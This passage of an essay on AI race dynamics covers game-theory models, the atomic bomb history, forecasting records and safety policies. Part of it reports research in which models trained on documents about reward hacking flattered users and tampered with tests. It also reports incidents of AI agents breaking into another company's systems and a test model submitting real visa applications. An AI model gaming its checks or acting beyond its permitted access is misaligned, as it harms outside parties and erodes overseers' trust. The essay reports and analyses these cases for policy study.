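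A protective measure could backfire by making racing more attractive. Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both keep pace with safety research, and racing carries a fixed yearly risk of disaster. At a risk of 6%, keeping pace is worth more to the firms, and it can last because each would match any acceleration by the other. If better defenses then cut the risk to 4%, racing becomes worth more and both firms race. Each year of racing is now a third less dangerous, but the chance of disaster within ten years has risen from zero to about one in three. Speeding up safety research instead makes keeping pace more attractive.

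Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about secrecy than Armstrong and colleagues do. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it releases them, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more tempting. Openness therefore helps firms hold back. The two results are compatible because openness lets a rival respond either by cutting corners or by punishing a firm that breaks an understanding.

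The effect of fear also differs between models. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a higher risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which rational actors deploy a dangerous system. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe would hit everyone regardless of who caused it, so an actor that holds back gives up the prize but still faces the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms have a steady income to lose and can respond to each other's moves. A warning that persuades everyone of the danger could therefore calm one race and intensify another. *Strategic Preemption* also finds that checking each side's research slows the race during development but makes its final stage less stable, though an agreement to share the prize can reduce that instability.

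The strictness of a rule can matter as much as its aim. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a company that builds a general AI model and another that adapts it for customers. Both can add safety, and they share the revenue. In the simple case below, revenue is twice the final level of safety, the companies split it equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds.

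| Minimum safety required | Safety added by model maker | Final safety | Model maker's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 from the adapter | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 1.2 from the adapter | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 from the maker, 1.2 from the adapter | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Without any rule, the companies would have reached a safety level of 1.0. Requiring 0.8 from the adapter alone lowers safety, because the model maker can do nothing and leave the adapter to meet the standard. A stricter rule on the adapter alone raises safety but eliminates the adapter's profit. Suitable standards for both companies raise safety and increase each company's profit. Laufer and colleagues find that a weak rule on the adapter alone lowers safety in a wide range of settings, provided that the model maker would have invested something in safety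 without regulation. The foundation would therefore want to know which company a safety law covers before campaigning for it.

### The American bomb and the German one

The historical record is harder to interpret than these models. In early 1939 German chemists announced that they had split the uranium atom. The physicist Leo Szilard, a refugee in the United States, then learned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. According to the history site Not Even Past, the only explanation he saw was that Germany was developing an atomic bomb.

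The Library of Congress' *Einstein's Fateful Letter* (2020) explains that Szilard and two fellow physicists first approached Albert Einstein about keeping uranium from the Belgian Congo out of German hands. This led to the *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939), which warned the president that uranium might soon become an important source of energy. The scientists wanted the United States to have a bomb before Hitler did. Some also hoped that such a terrible weapon would force governments to accept controls strong enough to end war.

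Roosevelt received the letter that October and set up a small committee on uranium. He approved a larger program in late 1941 and full-scale production in 1942. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the atomic research at the University of Chicago, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American ones were due. He had no intelligence about the German program and assumed that German scientists knew what he knew. They did, but they had concluded that a bomb would take too much effort, and Germany gave up the race at about the time Roosevelt approved full-scale production.

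By the end of 1943 British intelligence had decided that the German atomic bomb program was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American program, replied that he couldn't rely on this conclusion while any doubt remained. In November 1944 a scientific mission following the Allied armies found that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. CERN Courier reports that at Los Alamos, where scientists were designing the American bomb, fear of a German bomb was giving way to fear of a postwar arms race, yet few people asked whether to continue. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left. In August 1945 the United States dropped atomic bombs on two cities in Japan, which had no prospect of building its own. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

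According to the Deutsches Historisches Museum's *The Race for the Atomic Bomb*, Einstein later told Newsweek that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Historians disagree about how much his letter mattered. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017) credits it with changing the course of history. Wellerstein, in *If Einstein Had Never Been Born, Would We Still Have Nuclear Weapons?*, gives Einstein a smaller role than most people do. The delay between the letter and the decision to build a bomb supports Wellerstein's view. British scientists were also working on the problem, and their finding that a bomb was feasible helped persuade the Americans.

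It is also unclear whether the push for a bomb did harm. In 1942 nobody in Washington could rule out a German bomb, so insuring against one was reasonable, even though the danger turned out to be small. Continuing at full speed after November 1944 is harder to defend on the original grounds. The scientists by then had the feedback that the fourth view relies on, but the project also had a budget, a staff and a new target. Judging the total effect also requires weighing the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki against those a longer war would have caused, and decades of nuclear danger against whatever wars the bomb prevented.

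### Warnings that helped to found companies

In the 2000s, few people publicly argued that AI more capable than humans could be catastrophic. Two of the best known were Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They wanted researchers to learn how to make such systems safe before anyone built one.

Some of the people who listened decided to build one themselves. Shane Legg, who already took the danger seriously, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis and Legg met one of their first investors, Peter Thiel, through a conference organized by Yudkowsky's institute. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Later that year Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* and suggested that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk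 that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and several others launched OpenAI that December. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, partly out of concern about safety.

The emails, which became public in a lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI, show that OpenAI was founded partly out of fear of what Google might do with AI. In 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of general AI, by helping DeepMind get funding and by influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this about a critic, but he also had first-hand knowledge of that decision.

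It is harder to show that the warnings made advanced AI arrive sooner. The image-recognition breakthrough of 2012 came from the University of Toronto, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Neither depended on anyone's fear of superintelligence. But OpenAI led in building ever larger language models, and its release of ChatGPT in 2022 set off a commercial race, though another company might have done the same a year or two later.

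The warnings also created much of the field of AI safety, and they may still be influencing the companies' leaders. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon expressed support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back the tools a slowdown would require. Leaders who had never worried about the danger would have been less likely to support one. Critics, however, suspect that government intervention would mainly protect established firms.

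Rough numbers show why the net effect remains in dispute. Suppose the warnings brought advanced AI forward by one to four years, and each lost year of preparation raises the chance of disaster by 0.5 percentage points. Suppose also that the safety research they inspired lowers that chance by 0.5 to 3 points. The net effect could then be anything from a 1.5-point increase in risk to a 2.5-point decrease.

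### Chip controls and training data

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China to slow its development of AI, especially for military use. The controls reduce the computing power that Chinese companies can buy, but they also give those companies a reason to support Chinese chipmakers and get more out of each chip. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with the American rules. DeepSeek's engineers had found ways to work around the slower connections between the chips.

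Opponents of the controls see this as proof that scarcity made DeepSeek more inventive. Supporters can point to an interview earlier that year in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem was access to chips rather than money. Both sides can be right, since nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with all the chips it wanted. The balance of help and harm may also change over time. Friederich draws a parallel with climate policy, where subsidies for a few popular technologies can cut emissions quickly but make it very costly to eliminate emissions entirely.

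Even if the controls hold China back, that might not make the race safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* studies states that must decide whether to use a risky technology before they know how to control it. In that study, the lagging country's behavior depends on how hostile the rivals are. If they are only moderately hostile, it does not use the technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize research by the same group in which a wider gap lowers the risk when hostility is low and raises it when hostility is high. Controls that widen the gap could therefore reduce the danger between mildly hostile rivals but increase it between very hostile ones, and the controls themselves may add to the hostility.

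Writing about misaligned AI may also make AI more likely to misbehave, because language models learn from internet text, which includes thousands of stories and essays about machines that deceive people. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), researchers at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents that described AI systems cheating to get good scores. The documents contained no demonstrations of cheating, yet the model became more likely to flatter users and sometimes tampered with the tests meant to check its code. Further training of the kind companies give their products removed the worst of this behavior.

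*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Cameron Tice and colleagues, tested the idea on models trained from scratch. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't eliminate them. The models had only 6.9 billion parameters. The experiments also used far more documents than any one author could write, so a single essay on the dangers of AI would do little harm this way. Companies can also filter such essays out of their training data or add better examples, which makes this harm easier to correct than most.

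### Can safety measures make failure worse?

Most of these backfires depend on how particular people or machines respond. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures can do harm in a more general way. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. Without it she would break a few bones, but with it the fall would probably kill her.

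Their argument about AI has four premises. A serious failure will happen sooner or later. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be. Safety measures delay the first failure, and AI will be more powerful by then. And we shouldn't do things that we expect to make the outcome worse. It follows that we shouldn't make AI safer.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety could improve faster than the danger grows, because every safety measure relies on fallible people and machinery, and because preventing all harm requires more precision than causing harm. If safety only kept pace with danger on average, chance fluctuations would eventually allow a disaster.

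The conclusion depends heavily on the first premise. Suppose an early failure would do 10 units of damage and a later one 40. A measure that only delays the failure is then harmful. But if the measure might also prevent the failure altogether, it reduces expected damage when the chance of prevention is above 75%. The required chance would be lower if the extra years brought benefits such as new medicines, or gave people time to prepare for the failure.

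The argument also covers only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues describe a terrorist who will blow up a village, then a town and then a city. Saving the village makes the first attack bigger, since it now hits the town, but it would be absurd not to save the village. Similarly, an early AI failure prevents a later one only if people respond by stopping or becoming more careful. If they repair the fault and carry on, we suffer 10 units of damage and then 40. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their reasoning applies again to each new climb, but they admit that they have no decisive answer to someone who expects a severe failure to end the climbing for good.

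They also accept that some measures escape the argument. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab them as she fell. Aircraft checklists do not obviously make later crashes worse. The argument works best against measures that resemble chalk. These make an AI system more reliable and therefore more profitable, which attracts money for a more powerful one. Limits on how powerful AI systems can become would be like keeping the climber near the ground.

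### Unforeseen risks and misjudged ones

Defenders of the second view treat cases like these as evidence of unawareness, meaning that people had not thought of the outcomes that mattered. In 2026 a critic asked DiGiovanni for his clearest example of a sign flip, in which people were confident that something was good, learned a new fact and became confident that it was bad. DiGiovanni again cited the problem of people who replace large farm animals with many small ones. He said clear examples were harder to find in work on the distant future, because people in that field rarely feel confident to begin with.

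The critic did not accept the founding of AI companies as an example. Bostrom had coined the term "attention hazard" in 2011 for the danger of drawing attention to a threat, and the critic remembered someone saying at a conference in 2015 that Yudkowsky's institute was doing net harm for this reason. In the critic's view, people knew about the risk but underestimated it. DiGiovanni answered that they had only a general idea that warnings might backfire, without a detailed picture of how, and so gave the possibility too little weight.

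The distinction matters because people can get better at judging known risks by tracking their predictions, but they can't do this for risks they haven't conceived of. Of the cases above, the atomic bomb fits the critic's description best, since everyone involved knew that the German program might be weak. Opponents of chip controls likewise predicted that China would build up its own industry. The effect on training data is a better example of unawareness. Hardly anyone who wrote about dangerous AI in 2005 could have guessed that future systems would learn how to behave partly from what people had written about them.

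The critic also thought that new considerations were appearing less often, and that debates among people trying to do the most good had mostly refined ideas already familiar in 2016. Another participant replied that this movement was too young to be a fair test. Chinese alchemists looking for an elixir of eternal life discovered gunpowder, and perhaps no amount of careful reasoning would have led them to expect modern artillery. But someone else would probably have discovered gunpowder later, so even this case doesn't tell us how much harm the alchemists did.

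### What a list of backfires leaves out

A list of backfires, like a list of sign flips, can't show how common such cases are. Suppose that out of 100 interventions, 60 help, 30 do nothing and 10 backfire. Writers might remember eight of the ten backfires because they make good stories, but only six of the 60 successes, because a success often consists of something not happening. More than half of the cases on their list would then be backfires, although the true rate is one in ten. But the list would also omit the worst backfires, since nobody would be left to record an intervention that ended in extinction.

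Successes are easy to find. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and radioactive fallout declined. The treaty achieved its aim of protecting people's health, but it didn't end the arms race, because the tests moved underground. That same year President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is probably part of the reason, along with American security guarantees and the cost of building a bomb. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which is now recovering.

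The closest parallel to the foundation's problem comes from biology. In 1974 leading researchers called for a pause in certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. At a conference at Asilomar in California the following year, they agreed to resume most of the work under strict containment. As experiments went on without the feared accidents, governments relaxed the rules. The researchers could learn within a few years that they had been too cautious, and they had lost little more than time.

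## How far ahead can the course of a race be forecast?

The biologists who met at Asilomar could learn from experience, but anyone who wants to know whether an intervention will help or harm before acting has to rely on a forecast. Nobody knows how fast errors grow in a race, so the formula for the predictability horizon doesn't help. Researchers can, however, check how well people have forecast politics and technology in the past.

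### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event a probability f, the score is

(f − x)²

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. One score means very little, because even a perfect forecaster's 90% predictions fail one time in ten, so researchers average over many questions.

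Low scores are easy to get when events are rare. If one country in ten changes its borders, a forecaster who knows nothing about the countries and always gives a probability of zero still averages 0.10. Checking whether forecasters beat a simple rule such as "nothing will change" is more informative.

The Brier score also hardly distinguishes between degrees of overconfidence about disasters. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.98 and one who gave it 0.01% scores 0.9998. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is 4.6 for the first and 9.2 for the second. For this reason, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) recommends the logarithmic score for catastrophes.

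### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Good evidence about long-range forecasts is scarce. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* observes that writers argue for or against such forecasts by listing a few that came true or failed badly. A proper experiment would take at least ten years to produce results. Tetlock and colleagues avoided the wait because Tetlock had asked forecasters suitable questions decades earlier.

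In 1988, 13 people estimated the chances that various countries would openly declare that they had nuclear weapons, and test one, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered the same question, and also estimated the chances that the borders of various countries would change through secession, war or negotiation. Some were experts on the subject, and the rest were well-educated generalists. The researchers picked things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance, and left out countries, such as Iceland, where the answer was obvious. The table gives average Brier scores.

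| Years ahead | Nuclear weapons: "no change" rule | Experts | Others | Borders: "no change" rule | Experts | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over 25 years, the nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9% to those that didn't. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. Expertise on borders made no difference, perhaps because people understand the engineering behind a bomb much better than the politics of secession.

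Errors grew with time, partly because there were more changes to predict. Compared with the "no change" rule, the nuclear experts reduced the error by about 70% at ten years and 58% at 25. For borders, the reductions were about 46% and 35%. Accuracy therefore faded over decades, which fits the earlier finding that the slow parts of a system can stay predictable much longer than the fast parts.

Forecasters also tended to underestimate how risk builds up. A 10% chance of an event in each five-year period amounts to a 41% chance over 25 years, but most people who gave a five-year chance of 10% or more gave a 25-year chance that was too low to match it. The nuclear experts came closest to matching the two.

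This result is encouraging but fragile. Only three countries on the list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) declared nuclear weapons, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The scores also reflect only one of the ways history could have gone. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, against 13% for the other forecasters. The experts scored better because no nuclear weapon was used. If there had been a nuclear war, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues admit that we will never know whether the true risk in those years was 5% a year or a billion times smaller.

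They also fitted a curve to the scores and extended it. After a little more than 50 years, forecasts about borders would be no better than always saying 50%, while the nuclear experts would still do better than that after 100 years. But always saying 50% is a very weak standard, since the "no change" rule easily beats it, and a curve fitted to 25 years of data is a poor guide to the next 75. No forecasting record exists for the thousands of years that concern defenders of the third view.

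### What forecasters missed about AI

AI changes faster than borders do. In 2022, 169 forecasters took part in a large tournament on dangers to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. On AI, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened.

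| What AI had achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

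The Olympiad forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters. The four misses are less independent than they look, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to get all four wrong.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Experts did better on AI, as the table shows, but worse on climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which stayed higher than both groups had predicted. The experts may simply have been more optimistic about new technology, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate.

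Both did far better than members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends, where such rules do well. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat extending the trend.

The most accurate forecasters on the near-term questions were no more and no less worried about human extinction than the least accurate. Near-term accuracy therefore didn't show whose views of long-run danger to trust, as the organizers had hoped it would. With 38 questions, the comparison could have missed a weak connection, and the next large batch of answers won't be available until 2030. For now, the foundation can't settle a dispute about the danger of AI by siding with whoever did best on questions about benchmarks.

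Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes how the organizers put the two groups in teams to talk to each other and offered prizes. The organizers expected the groups' estimates to converge, but they mostly didn't. Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar things have happened before. Their defenders can argue that this keeps them from being swayed by exciting stories, but it can also mislead them when a technology is doing something for the first time.

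### Surprises in 2026

In August and September 2025, the *Wave 2* (2025) survey asked 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people working in industry, whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems. The proof was found with Anthropic's AI, Claude.

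This was a decent forecast by its Brier score of 0.16. But if the 60% chance of success by 2040 is spread evenly over time, it implies only about a 5% chance by November 2026. Forecasters who expected AI to keep improving would presumably have put even less of the probability that early.

A second forecast became outdated even faster. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median answers of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's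 Mythos model.

The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a forecast's score can depend on the wording of the question. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve all of the test's environments, while leading AI models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for the company's models and 70.3% with the standard one. A forecaster who in March gave a 10% chance of a model passing 90% by the end of November would have a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.81 if the adapted setup counted and 0.01 if it didn't.

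People who follow AI closely still disagree about what comes next. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put superintelligence most of a decade away or more, but in November he wrote that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030. In a debate Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports only slightly shorter timelines than before. Its forecasters model when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones.

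The institute's experts expected a longer wait. In the spring of 2026, they gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform a highly skilled professional at nearly all non-physical work, at a comparable cost. If that happened, their median date was 2050, compared with 2047 for the superforecasters. Since the previous summer, the superforecasters, who had done worse on AI in the tournament, had raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had.

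When a question depends on what the panel will agree on in future, a forecast about other people's opinions is easy to mistake for a forecast about the world. The institute had to revise the report it published with *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch announcement, after an error over a question like this.

If the foundation trains young safety researchers who need eight years to become useful, they will be ready too late on Patel's forecast but in time on Erdil's. Even if forecasters agreed on the dates, the foundation would not know whether the training was worth doing, because some of those researchers might end up making AI more capable.

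### Playing out the race

Because real technological races can't be rerun, some researchers study simulated ones. In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, players act as governments, such as the United States and China, and companies, such as Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games over four years. In these games, racing tended to make the situation less stable. Players often reached international agreements, but these were hard to maintain, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

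The forecasters behind *AI 2027* also run games. In one, an unusually worried and competent American government led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In another, the AIs won easily even though China's government was just as worried and competent. China had less computing power to bargain with and couldn't persuade even trading partners such as Brazil to support its proposal, though bolder play might have helped. A few choices can also greatly change a written scenario. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* changes two main assumptions of *AI 2027* and a few minor ones, and arrives at a very different story.

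These differences are not evidence of chaos, because swapping the roles of two superpowers is a large change, and chaos would require a trivial change to have the same effect. A designer could test for this by replaying a game with one irrelevant detail altered, but returning players would remember the first game, and new players would differ in other ways. RAND has run the same exercise four times, with players acting as the US president's senior security advisers in an AI crisis. Four runs can show some of the ways advisers might respond, but they are too few to estimate how often each response would occur.

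Even 43 games give only a rough estimate of how likely each ending is. If half of them had ended in disaster, the true rate for that game could easily be anywhere from 35% to 65%. An ending that never occurred could still have a chance of up to about 7%. More games would narrow these ranges but would not make the game more realistic, because its designers chose which moves were possible and how fast AI would improve, and the players risked nothing by losing.

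Games are more useful for finding possibilities nobody had considered. In the game with the worried Chinese government, missile strikes destroyed data centers and much of the world's stock of AI chips. Taiwan then became even more important, because a month of its chip production was now larger relative to the remaining stock. A foundation that had never thought of this would be slightly better informed after the game, though it still wouldn't know how likely such strikes were.

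### Predicting an event and predicting a difference

Almost all of this evidence concerns forecasts of what will happen. Someone choosing an intervention needs to know what difference it will make, which requires forecasting the chance that the race ends well both with the laboratory and without it. At most one of these two forecasts can ever be scored against the outcome, because only one of the two situations will occur.

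People can agree on how likely an event is and disagree about what would influence it. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997. The first thinks that North Korea has a 90% chance of getting nuclear weapons within ten years if its regime survives, but that the regime has only a 20% chance of surviving. The second reverses the two numbers. Both put the chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea at 18%, so they will get the same score. Suppose that a foreign aid program would raise the regime's chance of survival by 10 percentage points. That would raise the first forecaster's estimate by 9 points and the second's by 2.

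Accurate forecasts can make a helpful intervention look harmful. Suppose half of all races are calm and half are tense. Without a new laboratory, calm races end well 80% of the time and tense ones 40% of the time. A new laboratory raises either figure by 5 points. Foundations worry more about tense races, so they open a laboratory in 80% of those and only 20% of calm ones. Then 53% of races with a new laboratory end well, against 72% of races without one. A forecaster could predict both figures perfectly, and anyone who compared them would wrongly conclude that new laboratories do great harm.

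Skill at predicting events may therefore not carry over to predicting the difference an intervention would make, and there is little direct evidence on whether it does. The best case that it does comes from the nuclear experts. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the experts' answers to a few questions may explain their forecasts, including whether alliances and treaties could reassure a country and whether sanctions could make it give up its program. One expert wrote in 1997 that sanctions would be no match for nationalism in South Asia and North Korea. These are judgments about the effects of interventions, and the experts who made them did better than everyone else.

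However, the scores depend only on the final forecast, so an expert could score well on Pakistan while being wrong about why sanctions would fail there. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Long-Term Forecasting* doubts that even the methods of short-range forecasting carry over to long-range questions, whose answers depend on many more events, and compares the tournament's long-range answers to an opinion poll. DiGiovanni's objection to Lewis, that nobody has a track record of judging effects on the whole future, applies equally to superforecasters.

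Small effects make the problem worse. If the laboratory raises the chance of a good ending from 50% to 52%, a forecaster who knows this will outscore one who thinks the laboratory makes no difference by an average of only 0.0004 per race, while luck shifts the difference between their scores by about 0.02 each time. It would take about 10,000 similar races to tell the two forecasters apart with reasonable confidence.

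Nearer effects are easier to check. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, compared 173 AI forecasting programs with professional human forecasters on 297 questions that all had answers within months. Forecasters could practice on the effects of policies in the same way if governments introduced policies so that their effects could be compared. For example, if several American states passed the same safety law in a random order, forecasters could predict how much more companies in the early states would spend on safety in the first year, and researchers could score the predictions. A foundation that plans to adjust its strategy as it goes mostly needs forecasts that look about this far ahead. These forecasts still wouldn't show whether the extra spending made a catastrophe less likely.

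## Choosing among interventions under each view

Suppose a foundation is considering five ways to influence the AI race and has to spend its money long before anyone can score its forecasts. It could fund technical safety research, start a company that builds frontier AI (the most capable systems) under strict safety rules, campaign for an international slowdown, press for laws that make companies report dangerous incidents, or help governments build institutions that can respond to problems later. People proposed or carried out versions of all five in 2026. Each has systematic effects, both good and bad, so none is a case of simple cluelessness.

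### Five interventions and their effects

Technical safety research looks for ways to make AI systems do what people want and to detect when they don't. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wrote in November that current techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. But better techniques can attract investment in more powerful systems, and some safety researchers may leave for teams that aim only to make AI more capable.

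A new frontier company adds a competitor, but it may also change how the others behave. Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls this a race to the top. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Commercial pressure also works against a race to the top. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that before its stock-market listing in November, Anthropic repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests.

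Amodei wants to slow AI development but considers a complete halt impractical and undesirable. Under his proposal of 30 November, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait and has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) supports a slowdown mainly because it would give time to set up independent tests of dangerous abilities, joint monitoring of incidents and checks against secret development.

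The main difficulty is getting everyone to slow down together. Anthropic has warned that if one company stops alone, its rivals will race ahead, and that AI training is far easier to hide than a missile silo. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI models could escape human control, warns Anthropic* also reports the objections that Anthropic is trying to hold back its competitors and that a slowdown could hand China the lead. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed a 2026 statement asking for tools to control the pace because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

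Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a large developer that fails to report at $1 million per violation. Large developers are those with yearly revenue above $500 million, so each fine is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

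The law also misses important cases. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup, but California officials said the breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* adds that OpenAI did notify the European Union, whose rules don't require an independent investigation. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains that, at the federal level, a company that finds alarming behavior in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if nobody has been harmed yet.

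Companies sometimes report such behavior anyway. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had failed to load a practice copy of a US visa form, found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete applications. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how the White House then demanded immediate disclosure of incidents and put an official in charge of designing a process for it. A badly designed process could backfire, because a company that must report every fault has a reason to look less hard for faults, and a detailed public report could teach attackers what to try.

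The argument for building institutions predates the current race. *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006) observes that Gutenberg used the printing press to print Bibles, and that an improved version was later used to mass-produce *Mein Kampf*. It suggests that looking back at earlier revolutions might make people more modest about long-term prediction and more interested in institutions that gather information and make decisions.

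The UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a similar approach in November 2026, called the "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails that the compact would commit governments to. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should benefit the public. The compact combines incident reporting with institution building, and none of the guardrails requires a company to slow down.

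Burnham hopes to get agreement at a summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. That may be late if Amodei is right about how soon "powerful AI" could arrive.

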